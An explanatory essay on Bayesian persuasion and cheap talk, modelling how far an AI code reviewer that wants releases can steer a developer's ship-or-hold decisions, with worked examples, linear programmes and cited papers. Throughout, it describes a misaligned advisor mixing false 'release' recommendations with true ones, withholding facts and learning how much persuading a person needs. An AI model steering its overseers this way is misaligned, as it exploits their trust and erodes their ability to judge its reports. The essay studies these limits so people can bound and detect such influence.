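# How far an informed AI advisor can steer the decisions of the people it advises

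## The decision, the advisor's private information and the two incentive constraints

An AI system that gives advice often has more information than the person it advises. For example, a system that has read every line of a program and run all its tests can judge the program's faults better than the developer who must decide whether to ship it. The developer could simply follow the advice if the system's goals matched their own. Otherwise, the developer must decide how far to rely on an informed party with a stake in the outcome, a problem economists have studied for decades.

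The advisor, whom economists call the sender, has private information and makes a recommendation. The recipient, or receiver, hears it and decides. The state is the fact that matters for the decision, and the advisor knows more about it than the recipient does. The recipient starts with a probability for each possible state, called the prior, and revises it after hearing the advice. The revised probability is called the posterior. Steering means that the advice moves the recipient's decisions towards what the advisor wants.

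### A release decision

A developer must either release a software component or hold it back. The component is ready with probability 0.3. An AI reviewer has examined it and knows whether it is ready.

| | Ready (probability 0.3) | Not ready (probability 0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's payoff from release | +1 | −1 |
| Developer's payoff from holding | 0 | 0 |
| Reviewer's payoff from release | 1 | 1 |
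| Reviewer's payoff from holding | 0 | 0 |

If the developer thinks the component is ready with probability p, releasing it has an expected payoff of p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, which is at least zero only when p is at least 1/2. At the prior of 0.3 the expected payoff is −0.4, so without advice the developer holds and gets 0. A developer who could see the state would release only when the component was ready, which happens 30% of the time, and would get 0.3 on average. The reviewer's knowledge is therefore worth at most 0.3 to the developer.

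The reviewer prefers release in both states. Training that rewarded shipped code would be enough to produce recommendations of this kind, so "prefers" doesn't imply that the reviewer has an inner life.

The numbers follow the best-known example in the field, from *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011), in which a prosecutor wants a conviction whatever the truth, and a judge starts with a 0.3 probability of guilt and convicts at 1/2 or above. *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (Yachbes and Tardos, 2026) replaces the prosecutor with a misaligned AI system. In its model, a human guesses a string of bits and scores a point for each correct guess, while the AI system observes the string and wants as many guesses of 1 as possible. With a single bit, this is the release decision on a different scale. The guesser earns a point for correctly choosing 0, while the developer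 earns nothing for correctly holding, so the guesser's average is always 0.7 higher than the developer's. The paper's benchmark is what the human would score from the prior alone, which is 0 for the developer.

(The roles can also run the other way. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Incentive Compatibility for AI Alignment in Sociotechnical Systems*, proposed that humans choose the information and AI agents act on it.)

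### What a recommendation reveals

How much the developer should read into the word "release" depends on when the reviewer uses it. A recommendation policy is the rule that says what the advisor recommends, and how often, in each state. Suppose the reviewer recommends release for every ready component and also for one in five of those that are not ready. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior:

P(ready | "release") = P("release" | ready) × P(ready) ÷ P("release")

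= (1 × 0.3) ÷ (1 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.30 ÷ 0.44 ≈ 0.68

Out of 1,000 components, the reviewer recommends releasing all 300 that are ready and 140 of the 700 that are not. So 300 of the 440 components recommended for release are ready, which gives a posterior of about 0.68. After "hold" the posterior is 0, because under this policy the reviewer never recommends holding a ready component. Weighted by how often each occurs, the two posteriors average back to the prior (0.44 × 0.68 + 0.56 × 0 ≈ 0.30). This holds for every policy, so an advisor can spread out the recipient's beliefs but cannot shift their average.

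Since 0.68 is above 1/2, the developer follows the recommendation and releases 440 components in 1,000. Without advice, they would release none. With full information, they would release only 300 of the 440, so the advice steers them into 140 releases they would not have wanted. The advice still helps them, because their average payoff of 0.16 is higher than it would be without advice, though well below the 0.3 they would get with full information.

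### Obedience and truth-telling

A policy can move a recipient only if the recipient is willing to go along with it. The obedience constraint is the condition that following a recommendation is the recipient's best choice, given what the recommendation reveals. Write μ(ω) for the prior probability of state ω, π(a | ω) for the probability that the policy recommends action a in that state, and u for the recipient's payoff. Then for every recommended action a and every alternative b:

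Σ_ω μ(ω) π(a | ω) [u(a, ω) − u(b, ω)] ≥ 0

In the release example, let x be the chance that the policy recommends release for a ready component, and y the chance for one that is not ready. Obedience to "release" requires

0.3x − 0.7y ≥ 0

and obedience to "hold" requires

0.3(1 − x) − 0.7(1 − y) ≤ 0.

The policy above, with x = 1 and y = 0.2, gives 0.30 − 0.14 = 0.16 for "release" and passes. If y rises to 0.6, the sum is 0.30 − 0.42 = −0.12. The posterior after "release" is then about 0.42, and a developer who knows the policy holds even when advised to release. Any policy that satisfies the condition for "release" also satisfies the one for "hold", since the developer was inclined to hold from the start. Bergemann and Morris (2016), in *Information Design, Bayesian Persuasion, and Bayes Correlated Equilibrium*, find the same asymmetry for a bank regulator who wants a depositor not to withdraw.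 In that case, only the recommendation to stay with the bank limits the regulator. At a posterior of exactly 1/2 the developer is indifferent, and the usual convention, which Kamenica and Gentzkow adopt, is that the recipient does what the advisor wants.

Obedience also protects the recipient, because someone who follows a recommendation only when it is their best choice cannot do worse on average than if they ignored the advisor.

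The advisor's side of the problem is the truth-telling constraint, the condition that the advisor does at least as well by reporting honestly as by misreporting. To see it at work, imagine that the reviewer enters "ready" or "not ready" on a form and that a fixed program turns the entry into a recommendation, using the probabilities x and y. With v for the advisor's payoff, honesty requires that for every true state ω and every false report ω′:

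Σ_a π(a | ω) v(a, ω) ≥ Σ_a π(a | ω′) v(a, ω)

The reviewer's payoff is the chance of a release. When the component is not ready, an honest entry yields y and a false one yields x, so honesty requires y ≥ x. When it is ready, honesty requires x ≥ y. Both hold only if x = y, and then the recommendation does not depend on whether the component is ready. A reviewer with the developer's own payoffs would not face this conflict. Under a policy of full disclosure, it would get 0 for honestly reporting an unready component and −1 for passing it off as ready.

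A policy can satisfy either constraint without the other. Full disclosure (x = 1, y = 0) easily satisfies obedience but violates truth-telling, because this reviewer would rather enter "ready" every time. A policy that always recommends release (x = y = 1) gives the reviewer no reason to lie, but the developer will not follow it, because doing so gives the developer a payoff of −0.4.

The truth-telling constraint applies when the advisor lacks commitment, the ability to fix its policy in advance in a way the recipient knows and can rely on. The field's two founding models differ on this. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982), a better-informed sender without commitment chooses what to tell a receiver, whose action then determines the welfare of both. Such advice is called cheap talk because it is free, uncheckable and not binding. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's model,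 known as Bayesian persuasion, the sender chooses a policy in the open and cannot distort or conceal the result it produces, so only the obedience constraint limits the sender. The gap between the two models is as wide as it could be in the release example, because with cheap talk x must equal y and the developer never releases.

The advisor's constraint changes when the advisor has evidence. In *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (2025), the advisor can prove the state, so an outcome must give the advisor at least as much in every state as proving that state would. A reviewer who can prove that a component is ready would never accept less than a 100% chance of its release.

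### Why one recommendation can stand for any report

Limiting the advisor to two possible messages in the model does not change which decisions can result, even though an articulate AI system could do much more than choose between two messages. Real reviewers, for example, write paragraphs, attach test logs and add caveats.

Suppose the reviewer has three possible reports. For ready components it writes "no faults found" 60% of the time and "minor warnings" 40% of the time. For unready ones it writes "no faults found" 5% of the time, "minor warnings" 15% and "serious faults" 80%. The developer's posterior probabilities that the component is ready are about 0.84, 0.53 and 0, so the developer releases after either of the milder reports and holds after "serious faults". If the reviewer writes "release" in place of both milder reports, the developer sees it for every ready component and 20% of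 unready ones, as in the earlier policy. The posterior after "release" is 0.68, a weighted average of 0.84 and 0.53. Because both of those are above 1/2, the average is too, and the developer releases in exactly the same cases as before. Any set of reports, however long or subtle, can be reduced in the same way to one recommendation per action.

Kamenica and Gentzkow prove this for an advisor with commitment and liken it to the revelation principle, an older and broader result. Myerson (2007) explains that principle in his Nobel lecture, *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, by imagining a trustworthy mediator. In any institution where people have private information, send each other messages and act, and where each is already doing the best they can given what the others do, a mediator could reproduce the outcome. It would ask everyone in confidence for what they know, work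 out the lies they would have told and the actions they would then have taken, and recommend those actions. Nobody gains by lying to the mediator, because it already lies for them as well as they could themselves. So to find what rational people could bring about under any rules of communication, it is enough to consider plans in which everyone does best by being honest with the mediator and following its recommendations.

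"Honesty" here means reporting truthfully to the mediator or on the form. The plan that turns reports into recommendations may still be misleading. A reviewer that truthfully enters "not ready", knowing that one in five such entries will come out as "release", is still honest in this sense if no other entry would serve it better.

The shortcut also assumes that the developer knows nothing beyond the prior. Suppose the developer also has a test that is right 80% of the time. If that test fails and the reviewer, using the one-in-five policy, recommends release, the probability that the component is ready is about 0.35, and the developer holds the component back. The reviewer's policy must now satisfy the obedience constraint separately for each thing the developer might privately know. Bergemann and Morris show that an advisor can bring about a smaller range of outcomes when the recipient is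 better informed. They also consider a regulator who has to ask the depositor what he knows. In that case the truth-telling constraint applies to the depositor, since it applies to whoever has something to report.

### Informing and manipulating

The analysis so far assumes a recipient who makes no mistakes. Kamenica (2019) distinguishes three ways to influence behaviour: change people's incentives, make an action easier for them, or give them information. Bayesian persuasion uses the third, and its recipient understands how the information arises and reasons correctly from it. An advisor can therefore steer even a fully rational recipient. The developer in the example knows the policy and applies Bayes' rule correctly, but still releases 140 unready components in every 1,000.

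Other kinds of influence work only because people reason imperfectly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) cites evidence that patients are more likely to choose an operation with "a 90% survival rate" than one with "a 10% fatality rate". The two phrases carry the same information, so a patient who reasoned perfectly would respond to both the same way. An AI reviewer can likewise choose between "passes 90% of tests" and "fails 10%".

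The difference affects how low the developer's payoff can fall. If the developer believes the reviewer is fully honest, but it actually recommends release for 60% of unready components, the developer will release 720 components in 1,000, of which 420 are not ready. The average payoff is −0.12, which is worse than having no reviewer. Obedience no longer guarantees the developer at least the payoff of having no reviewer, because the developer is mistaken about the policy behind the recommendations.

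Philosophers disagree about whether the first kind of influence should be called informing and the second manipulation. On one view in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, manipulation is hidden influence, so a developer who knows the policy is not a victim of it. On another, manipulation is trickery that induces a faulty belief or emotion. The developer's belief of 0.68 is the one the evidence warrants, though someone who holds this view could reply that in the 140 bad cases the reviewer meant the developer to lean towards a falsehood. The entry also allows that merely selecting which true facts to present might manipulate. It discusses two philosophers, Moti Gorin and Massimo Renzo, who both deny that manipulation has to bypass reason. For Gorin, it is influence that deliberately fails to track reasons. For Renzo, it exploits a person's ability to respond to reasons in order to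 make them fall short. By those standards, the one-in-five policy looks manipulative even though the developer's reasoning is flawless.

The entry objects that such accounts do not settle which reasons count, and the verdict on the release example depends on the answer. If the reasons that count are those the evidence gives the developer, releasing at 0.68 responds to them perfectly. But if they are the facts about the component, the reviewer has led the developer away from them 140 times.

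Besides the accounts based on information and on error, a third family treats manipulation as pressure, such as nagging or sulking, that makes refusing more unpleasant. A reviewer that reopened the question every time the developer chose to hold would change the developer's payoffs without creating a false belief. *Interpersonal Manipulation* calls the trickery view the most influential account of manipulation, but goes on to reject it.

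Estimating how far an advisor can steer doesn't require settling how the word should be used, but it does require knowing whether an effect would persist in a recipient who knew the advisor's policy and made no mistakes. If it would, its size can be calculated from the obedience constraint. Otherwise, its size depends on how people actually err, which only experiments can measure.

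## Calculating the most that a known recommendation policy can achieve

Under the one-in-five policy, the developer releases 440 of every 1,000 components and still gains from listening to the reviewer. A reviewer maximizing releases could therefore recommend more of the unready components before the developer stopped following its advice. The obedience constraint determines how many more, as long as the developer knows the policy and the reviewer keeps to it.

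### The release decision as a linear programme

With x and y again standing for the chances that the policy recommends release for a ready and an unready component, the reviewer's problem is to

maximise 0.3x + 0.7y

subject to 0.3x − 0.7y ≥ 0, with x and y between 0 and 1.

The first line is the share of components the developer releases, and the second is the obedience constraint for "release". The constraint for "hold" adds nothing, so it drops out. Mathematicians call this a linear programme, since the unknowns appear only multiplied by fixed numbers and added up. When such a problem has a best solution, one lies at a corner of the region that the constraints allow. Here the region is a triangle:

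| Corner | x | y | Releases per 1,000 | Developer's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never recommend release | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Full disclosure | 1 | 0 | 300 | 0.3 |
| As many releases as obedience allows | 1 | 3/7 | 600 | 0 |

Bergemann and Morris (2019) draw the same kind of triangle in *Information Design* for a government that wants a firm to invest. Its corners also represent no information, full information and a deliberate mixture.

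The reviewer does best at the third corner. The developer will follow a "release" recommendation only if at least half of the components that receive it are ready. The reviewer can therefore recommend releasing all 300 ready components and 300 of the 700 unready ones, a fraction of 3/7. The developer releases 60% of all components despite knowing that 70% are not ready.

No cleverer policy gets past 60%. Adding the obedience sum to the reviewer's objective gives

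(0.3x + 0.7y) + (0.3x − 0.7y) = 0.6x ≤ 0.6,

and since the second bracket cannot be negative, the first cannot exceed 0.6.

For any number of states and actions, the advisor chooses the probabilities π(a | ω) to

maximise Σ_ω Σ_a μ(ω) π(a | ω) v(a, ω)

subject to the obedience constraint for every pair of actions, with the probabilities in each state adding up to 1. Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion*, start from this programme and replace its numbers with text. One language model writes a recommendation letter, for instance, and another decides whether to accept the student. In the classic examples, their method reproduced the theoretical results.

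The programme needs a list of every state, which can be very long. A component with 30 features, each of which works or doesn't, has more than a billion states. Kamenica (2019), in *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design*, reports that computing the advisor's maximum is in general "#P-hard", a class of problems for which nobody expects to find a fast method. Fast methods exist for some highly symmetric problems, and for cases where recipients will follow advice that is only nearly their best choice.

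### Prior divided by threshold

For a yes-or-no choice in which the advisor always wants a yes, one division replaces the whole programme. Let p be the prior probability that yes is right, and let the threshold t be the lowest probability at which the recipient says yes. Suppose the recipient says yes in a share r of cases. Yes must be right in at least a share t of those, so the cases where the recipient says yes and is right make up at least r × t of the total. They cannot make up more than p. Therefore

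r ≤ p ÷ t,

or r ≤ 1 if the prior is already at the threshold or above. The advisor reaches the limit by recommending yes whenever it is right, and otherwise with probability p(1 − t) ÷ ((1 − p)t). With p = 0.3 and t = 0.5, these formulas give back 60% and 3/7.

The threshold depends on how much the developer loses from a mistake. If the developer gains 1 from a good release and loses L from a bad one, the threshold is L ÷ (1 + L).

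| Cost of a bad release | Threshold | Most releases per 1,000 | Of which not ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 600 | 300 |
| 1.5 | 0.6 | 500 | 200 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 375 | 75 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 333 | 33 |

The more harm a bad release does, the fewer releases the reviewer can induce. The developer's average payoff is still 0 in every row, because the greater harm from each bad release offsets the drop in their number. The prior matters as much as the threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, a developer with a prior of 0.1 releases at most 200 components in 1,000, while one with a prior of 0.45 releases up to 900.

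People who discount the advice are harder to persuade. *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver* (Pan, Tambe and colleagues, 2026) models a recipient who moves only part of the way from the prior to the correct posterior. If the developer moves 40% of the way, the reviewer has to supply evidence that justifies a belief of 0.3 + 0.2 ÷ 0.4 = 0.8 before the developer's own belief reaches 0.5. The limit falls to 375 releases, of which 75 are bad. Since this developer still loses only 1 from a bad release, they average 0.225. Their error protects them up to a point, but a developer who moves less than about 29% of the way never releases, whatever the evidence, and gets 0.

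A recipient could get the same protection deliberately by announcing a threshold higher than their payoffs justify. Kamenica and Gentzkow note that a recipient who can make binding threats could force full disclosure by promising to take the advisor's least favourite action whenever any doubt remains. The threat has to be binding because a developer who has demanded near-certainty would still rather release on evidence that justifies a confidence of only 0.7.

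### When an advisor reveals everything, something or nothing

Many advisors have goals more complicated than getting a yes. Kamenica and Gentzkow's general method starts with a graph of the advisor's payoff against the recipient's posterior. In the release example, the graph is a step function, equal to 0 for posteriors below 0.5 and 1 otherwise.

A policy splits the prior into posteriors that average back to it. If there are two posteriors, the advisor's average payoff is the height, at the prior, of the straight line joining the matching points on the graph. The most the advisor can get is therefore the height, at the prior, of the concave envelope, which is the lowest curve that lies on or above the graph and never bends upwards. For the step, the envelope rises in a straight line from 0 at a posterior of 0 to 1 at a posterior of 0.5 and then stays flat. Its height at 0.3 is 0.6.

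The drawing also shows the policy. The sloping line touches the graph at posteriors of 0 and 0.5, so the policy should create those two beliefs. They average 0.3 only if the developer's belief reaches 0.5 in 60% of cases. Half of the components in those cases are unready, which is 30% of all components, or 3/7 of the 70% that are unready.

The economists Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler devised this technique in the 1960s. According to Kamenica, they were working for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency to address the worry that the Russians might learn something about the American arsenal from American negotiating tactics.

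How much an advisor reveals depends on how the graph bends. Suppose that the developer, instead of choosing yes or no, gives the component to a share of users equal to the probability that it is ready. A reviewer whose payoff is the square root of that share gains most from reaching the first users. It gets √0.3 ≈ 0.55 from silence and only 0.3 from full disclosure, so it reveals nothing. If its payoff is instead the square of the share, it gains most from reaching the last users. It then gets 0.09 from silence and 0.3 from full disclosure, so it reveals everything. In general, an advisor reveals nothing if the graph is concave (bends downwards throughout) and everything if it is convex (bends upwards throughout). In the original example, a reviewer with the developer's own payoffs reveals everything because its graph is convex, flat at 0 up to 0.5 and rising to 1 after that.

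A step function is neither concave nor convex, so the reviewer's best policy depends on the developer's prior. When the prior is below 0.5, the reviewer mixes truth with falsehood. When it is 0.6, the developer would release everything without advice, so a reviewer that wants releases says nothing. The developer's average payoff is then 0.2, compared with 0.6 under full information.

An advisor can reveal just as much when its favourite outcome is far from the decision maker's as when it is close. Kamenica and Gentzkow analyse a lobbyist advising a politician whose ideal policy depends on the facts. The lobbyist's ideal is a weighted average of the politician's ideal and a fixed policy that the lobby favours. The lobbyist reveals everything if the politician's ideal has more than half the weight, and nothing if it has less than half. It makes no difference how extreme the fixed policy is,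 because the lobbyist cannot change the average of the politician's beliefs and so cannot pull the average decision towards that policy.

Closer agreement can reduce the information a recipient gets. When a developer's threshold drops from 0.8 to 0.5, the developer's view moves closer to the reviewer's, but the reviewer responds by passing 300 unready components instead of 75.

Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that when the recipient takes the action the advisor likes least, they can be certain that it is right. When they take a different action while still uncertain, they are typically indifferent between it and some alternative. The developer can therefore trust "hold" completely, but when the advisor recommends "release", they are no better off releasing than holding. Kamenica and Gentzkow compare this to a car salesman who frankly tells some customers that a car is not for them, which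 makes the remaining customers just willing enough to buy.

The method can be drawn only for two or three states. The theory still holds with more states, but finding the advisor's best policy then requires algebra or a computer.

### What the recipient can count on

Under the reviewer's best policy, the developer averages 0, the same as with no reviewer. Following the recommendations guarantees the developer at least this average, but gives them none of the 0.3 they could have gained from the reviewer's knowledge. The guarantee also applies only to the average. In 1,000 cases, the developer makes 300 bad releases, and the gains from 300 good ones offset the losses.

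The 60% limit holds even if the reviewer cannot commit to a policy. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that an advisor that can commit gains at least as much as it would under any other rules of communication with a rational recipient. An advisor that cannot commit can therefore achieve at most the same. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) takes the inability to commit to be the usual position of a language model.

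The developer's guarantee of averaging at least 0 also requires that they know the policy and start from the right prior. A developer who wrongly believes the reviewer is honest can end up below 0. So can one with the wrong prior. Suppose the developer thinks that 40% of components are ready when the true figure is 30%. The reviewer can then recommend two-thirds of the unready ones, because the developer still calculates a posterior of 0.5 after "release". The developer releases 767 components in 1,000, of which 467 are not ready, and averages −0.17. Kamenica reports a related result by Alonso and Câmara. In a broad class of cases where the two sides start from different priors, the advisor can almost always gain from some policy, even if the recipient's mistake already favours the advisor.

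The model also assumes that advice affects the recipient only through their beliefs, and that the list of states covers what matters. Both assumptions came up in 2022, when the economist Karthik Tadepalli asked on the forum LessWrong, in *Bayesian Persuasion?*, whether the model could help people learn from a persuasive AI. Charlie Steiner replied that a real AI system might get its judge to do something other than update by Bayes' rule. Eric Neyman doubted that anyone could list the possible states in most practical cases. He also objected that people choose an AI system's rewards, so they could simply penalise it for withholding information. He thought the harder problem was making it tell the truth, which the model assumes it does.

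Neyman is right about what the model assumes, but an advisor can be penalised for withholding information only if someone notices. A reviewer that writes "release" for 300 unready components has withheld the fact that they are unready, and the developer would need to know the state of each one to catch it.

The guarantee can also help people detect false assumptions. Kamenica and Gentzkow remark that if persuasion systematically harms its recipients, limited rationality may be the reason. If a developer has followed a reviewer for 1,000 releases and done clearly worse than they would have by holding every release, they can conclude that something in the list above was false, most likely their understanding of the policy or their prior.

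### A threshold the advisor cannot see

The reviewer has to know the developer's threshold to leave the developer with no gain from the advice. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 or 0.8 with equal chance and the reviewer can't tell which. If the reviewer aims for a posterior of 0.5, it can recommend release in 60% of cases, but the developer follows only if its threshold is 0.5, so the reviewer can expect releases in 30% of cases. If it aims for 0.8, it can recommend release in only 37.5% of cases, but the developer follows with either threshold. The second policy is better for the reviewer, and the concave envelope confirms that no policy does better.

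The lenient developer benefits from the possibility that they might have been strict. Out of every 1,000 components, they release 300 ready ones and 75 unready ones, for an average of 0.225 per component, or three-quarters of what full information would give them. The strict developer, who loses 4 on each unready release, averages 0.3 − 4 × 0.075 = 0 and so gains nothing.

This protection depends on how likely the strict type is. If a developer has a threshold of 0.8 with probability q, aiming for the lower threshold yields releases in 0.6 × (1 − q) of cases, which exceeds 0.375 whenever q is below 0.375. If only one developer in four is strict, the reviewer therefore does better by persuading only the lenient ones, who then gain nothing from the advice.

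The reviewer could ask developers for their thresholds, then offer the 60% policy to a developer who reports 0.5 and the more informative policy to one who reports 0.8. But a developer whose threshold is 0.5 would then report 0.8, because the more informative policy is worth 0.225 to them and the 60% policy is worth 0. *Persuasion of a Privately Informed Receiver* (Kolotilin, Mylovanov and colleagues, 2017) proves a general version of this result for two actions and payoffs that are linear in the state. An advisor can use a single policy for everyone to achieve any outcome it could achieve by tailoring its information to what recipients report about themselves.

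Private information about the component works in a similar way. Suppose the developer runs a test that is right 60% of the time and keeps the result to themselves. On its own the test is useless, because even after a pass the component is ready with probability of only about 0.39, and the developer holds. But the reviewer has to allow for the chance that the test failed. To persuade a developer with a failed test, its message alone must be worth 0.6, so it can recommend release in at most 0.3 ÷ 0.6 = 50% of cases. The developer then averages 0.10. A better test changes the picture again:

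| Developer's private test | Releases without reviewer | Releases with reviewer | Developer's payoff without reviewer | Developer's payoff with reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 60% | 0 | 0 |
| Right 60% of the time | 0% | 50% | 0 | 0.10 |
| Right 80% of the time | 38% | 43% | 0.10 | 0.10 |

When the developer has the 80% test, the reviewer's best policy uses two messages. The reviewer sends the weaker one in five cases out of six. It leaves the probability at 0.2, which is just enough for a developer whose test has passed to release. The stronger message puts the probability at 0.8, which is enough for any developer to release. This policy adds about 5 percentage points to the release rate, compared with 60 for a developer with no test.

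The recipient's information limits the advisor here partly because it is secret. Bergemann and Morris find that when the advisor can see what the recipient knows, that information affects what the advisor can achieve only if it would have changed the recipient's decision by itself. If the reviewer could see the result of the 60% test, it would adjust its policy to each result, and the release rate would return to 60%.

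An advisor that deals with the same person many times can learn how much persuading they need. In Pan and colleagues' model, the advisor doesn't know how heavily the recipient discounts its advice, and so doesn't know their threshold. It starts with messages strong enough to convince even a very sceptical recipient and weakens them in small steps until the recipient refuses. It then goes back to the last level that worked and continues in much smaller steps. The advisor does better to be cautious, because a message that is slightly too strong loses it only a little, while one that is slightly too weak loses it the whole decision.

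Over T rounds, an advisor who has to learn about the recipient loses more than one who knows the recipient from the start, but the total extra loss grows only as fast as log log T. Pan and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this rate. Using natural logs, log log T is about 2.6 for a million rounds and 3.3 for a trillion. A fixed hidden threshold therefore protects someone who takes advice once far better than someone who takes it every day.

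Outside information seems to protect the recipient for longer. *Learning to Persuade Privately Informed Receivers* (Vurankaya and Topcu, 2026) gives the recipient a source that the advisor never sees, such as an independent review site that customers read before they buy. The advisor varies the strength of its own messages and observes how often the recipient says yes in each state. Each jump in that frequency reveals one of the signals the hidden source can send.

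This method also works, but the bound on its total loss grows roughly as T to the power 3/4, so the advisor needs about 16 times as many rounds to halve the bound on its average loss per round. Computing the final policy can also take exponential time, though Vurankaya and Topcu do not prove that a faster method is impossible. Both learning results assume that the hidden feature stays fixed, so they do not cover a developer who changes their tests from time to time.

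### Many facts at once

A reviewer usually knows about more than one component, and correlations between them can force it to reveal information that helps the human. In Yachbes and Tardos's bit-guessing model, each bit corresponds to a component, with 1 meaning ready, and guessing 1 corresponds to releasing it. They show that when the AI system uses a policy that is optimal for itself, the human's score is at most 3/2 of what the human would get from the prior alone. This bound holds even if the AI system chooses the policy that is best for the human when several are optimal for itself.

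The proof starts by bounding the sum of the two scores. The human gets a point for each correct guess, and the advisor gets a point for each release. Together they can earn 2 points on a ready component but only 1 on a component that is not ready, because releasing it would be a wrong guess. With n components, their combined score cannot exceed n plus the expected number of ready components, so a higher guaranteed score for the advisor lowers the most the human can score.

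Yachbes and Tardos next describe a policy that guarantees the advisor a good score whatever the correlations. The advisor draws a second, fictitious string of components at random from the prior and shows the human both strings without saying which is real. Each string is real with probability 1/2, so a component shown as ready in either string is actually ready with probability at least 1/2, and the human releases it. A component with prior p is therefore released with probability 2p − p². For p = 0.3 that is 0.51, compared with 0.3 under honest advice and an obedience limit of 0.6. In general, this policy takes the advisor at least halfway from the expected number of ready components to the obedience limit.

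An optimal policy must do at least as well for the advisor. By the trade-off, the human's score can then be at most halfway between their score from the prior alone and a perfect score. Since anyone can guess at least half the bits correctly on average, the ratio is never more than 3/2. The ratio is undefined on the developer's scale, where the payoff without advice is 0, but the halfway limit still applies. For components that are each ready with probability 0.3, the developer can gain at most 0.15 per component out of a possible 0.3.

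The developer often gains nothing from the reviewer's advice. If the components are independent, the reviewer can apply the 3/7 policy to each one separately, reach the obedience limit on all of them, and leave the developer with the same payoff as without advice. If the prior is independent except for a share η of its weight, the developer gains at most η per component.

Correlation can limit the advisor, because a message about one component also carries information about others. Yachbes and Tardos measure this effect in a six-bit example. The prior allows only six strings, and the human scores 3.1 from the prior alone. The advisor uses one message for both 100101 and 100110, so that the human will guess 1 for each of the last two bits. But the two strings agree on the first four bits, so the human learns those for certain. Overall, the advisor scores 5, compared with 5.8 if the bits were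 independent with the same probabilities. The human gains exactly the 0.8 that the advisor loses and scores 3.9, which is 39/31, or about 1.26, times the score from the prior alone.

The maximum ratio lies between 39/31 and 3/2, but its exact value is not yet known. It is an upper limit on what the human can gain from such an advisor and does not guarantee any gain. The independent case shows that the gain can be zero, and the calculation already resolves every tie in the human's favor.

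### Several recipients

The same kind of programme covers an advisor with several recipients whose decisions affect one another. The policy now recommends an action to each of them, and each must find it best to follow, given their own recommendation and what it reveals about the state and about the other recommendations. For recipient i, every recommended action a_i and every alternative b_i, this means

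Σ μ(ω) π(a_i, a_−i | ω) [u_i(a_i, a_−i, ω) − u_i(b_i, a_−i, ω)] ≥ 0,

where a_−i stands for everyone else's actions and the sum runs over those actions and the states. As with a single recipient, private information adds further constraints. Bergemann and Morris call a policy that meets all these conditions a Bayes correlated equilibrium. The constraints are still linear, so the best policy for the advisor is still the solution to a linear programme.

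Together, these equilibria cover every outcome that extra information from any source could produce among rational recipients. An analyst can therefore calculate the range of possible outcomes without knowing what an advisor tells its users.

Suppose two teams each decide whether to release a product built on the same component. The payoffs are the same as before, except that each team gains an extra 0.1 if both release. The reviewer wants as many releases as possible. Its best policy is to give both teams the same recommendation publicly, because each is more willing to release if it knows that the other will. This produces releases in at most about 67% of cases if the teams are to have reason to follow the recommendations. If a joint release instead lowers each team's payoff by 0.1, the maximum is 57%, and the reviewer reaches it by advising the teams privately and never recommending release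 to both when the component is unready. Bergemann and Morris find the same pattern in their investment example, where public advice is best if each firm's investment makes the other's more profitable and private advice is best if it makes the other's less profitable.

These figures assume that the teams settle on the outcome the reviewer prefers. In the 67% case, both teams ignoring the reviewer is also stable, because a team that expected the other to ignore the advice would lose about 0.07 on average by following it.

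When an advisor has several recipients, even perfectly rational people can end up worse off than they would be without the advisor. Suppose each team loses 0.2 whenever the other releases, whether or not it releases too. This loss doesn't change which choice is best for either team, so the reviewer can still get each of them to release in 60% of cases. Each team then averages 0 from its own releases and loses an average of 0.12 from the other team's. Without the reviewer, neither would release and both would get 0. A team that ignores the reviewer still takes the loss, because the other team is following the advice.

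## Checking whether the advisor can bind itself to a policy

The reviewer can get 60% of components released only if the developer trusts its promise to follow the 3/7 policy, which it has an incentive to break. The policy requires it to write "hold" for 400 unready components in every 1,000, and each time it could get one more release by writing "release" instead, as long as the developer still trusted the policy. If nothing holds the reviewer to the policy, it writes "release" every time, the developer ignores it, and the share of components released falls from 60% to zero.

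Economists call an outcome like this, in which the messages carry no information, a babbling equilibrium. *Cheap Talk*, a set of MIT OpenCourseWare lecture slides, notes that every cheap-talk game has one, and that they are the only kind of equilibrium when there are two possible actions and the advisor always wants the same one.

The developer loses nothing when the policy collapses, because they averaged 0 under it. But a developer who wrongly believes the reviewer is bound by the 3/7 policy will release everything and average −0.4.

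### Advice on a scale

Cheap talk works better when the two sides disagree only about degree. Suppose the developer now chooses the share a of users who get the component. The right share, ω, is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and only the reviewer knows it. The developer loses (a − ω)² and the reviewer loses (a − ω − b)², so the reviewer always wants a share b higher than the right one. This is the standard example of Crawford and Sobel's model.

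The reviewer cannot credibly report an exact number. If the developer took the reviewer's numbers at face value, the reviewer would add b to each. If the developer subtracted b, the reviewer would add 2b, and so on. But a vaguer report can be credible, because when the only choices are "low" and "high", exaggerating moves the developer a long way, often further than the reviewer wants.

To find out how vague the report must be, divide the scale into N intervals with boundaries 0 = t₀ < t₁ < … < t_N = 1, and let the reviewer report only which interval contains ω. The developer's best response is the midpoint, a_j = (t_{j−1} + t_j) ÷ 2. At a boundary, the reviewer must be indifferent between the two neighbouring reports, since otherwise it would misreport cases just to one side. Its ideal share there is t_j + b, which must therefore lie halfway between the two midpoints:

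t_j + b = (a_j + a_{j+1}) ÷ 2 = (t_{j−1} + 2t_j + t_{j+1}) ÷ 4

Rearranging gives

t_{j+1} − t_j = (t_j − t_{j−1}) + 4b.

Each interval is 4b longer than the one below it. The reviewer is tempted to exaggerate upwards, so its high reports have to be vaguer than its low ones. If the first interval has length ℓ₁, the lengths add up to

Nℓ₁ + 2bN(N − 1) = 1,

and ℓ₁ is positive only if N(N − 1) < 1 ÷ (2b). The largest possible N is −½ + ½√(1 + 2/b), rounded up to a whole number.

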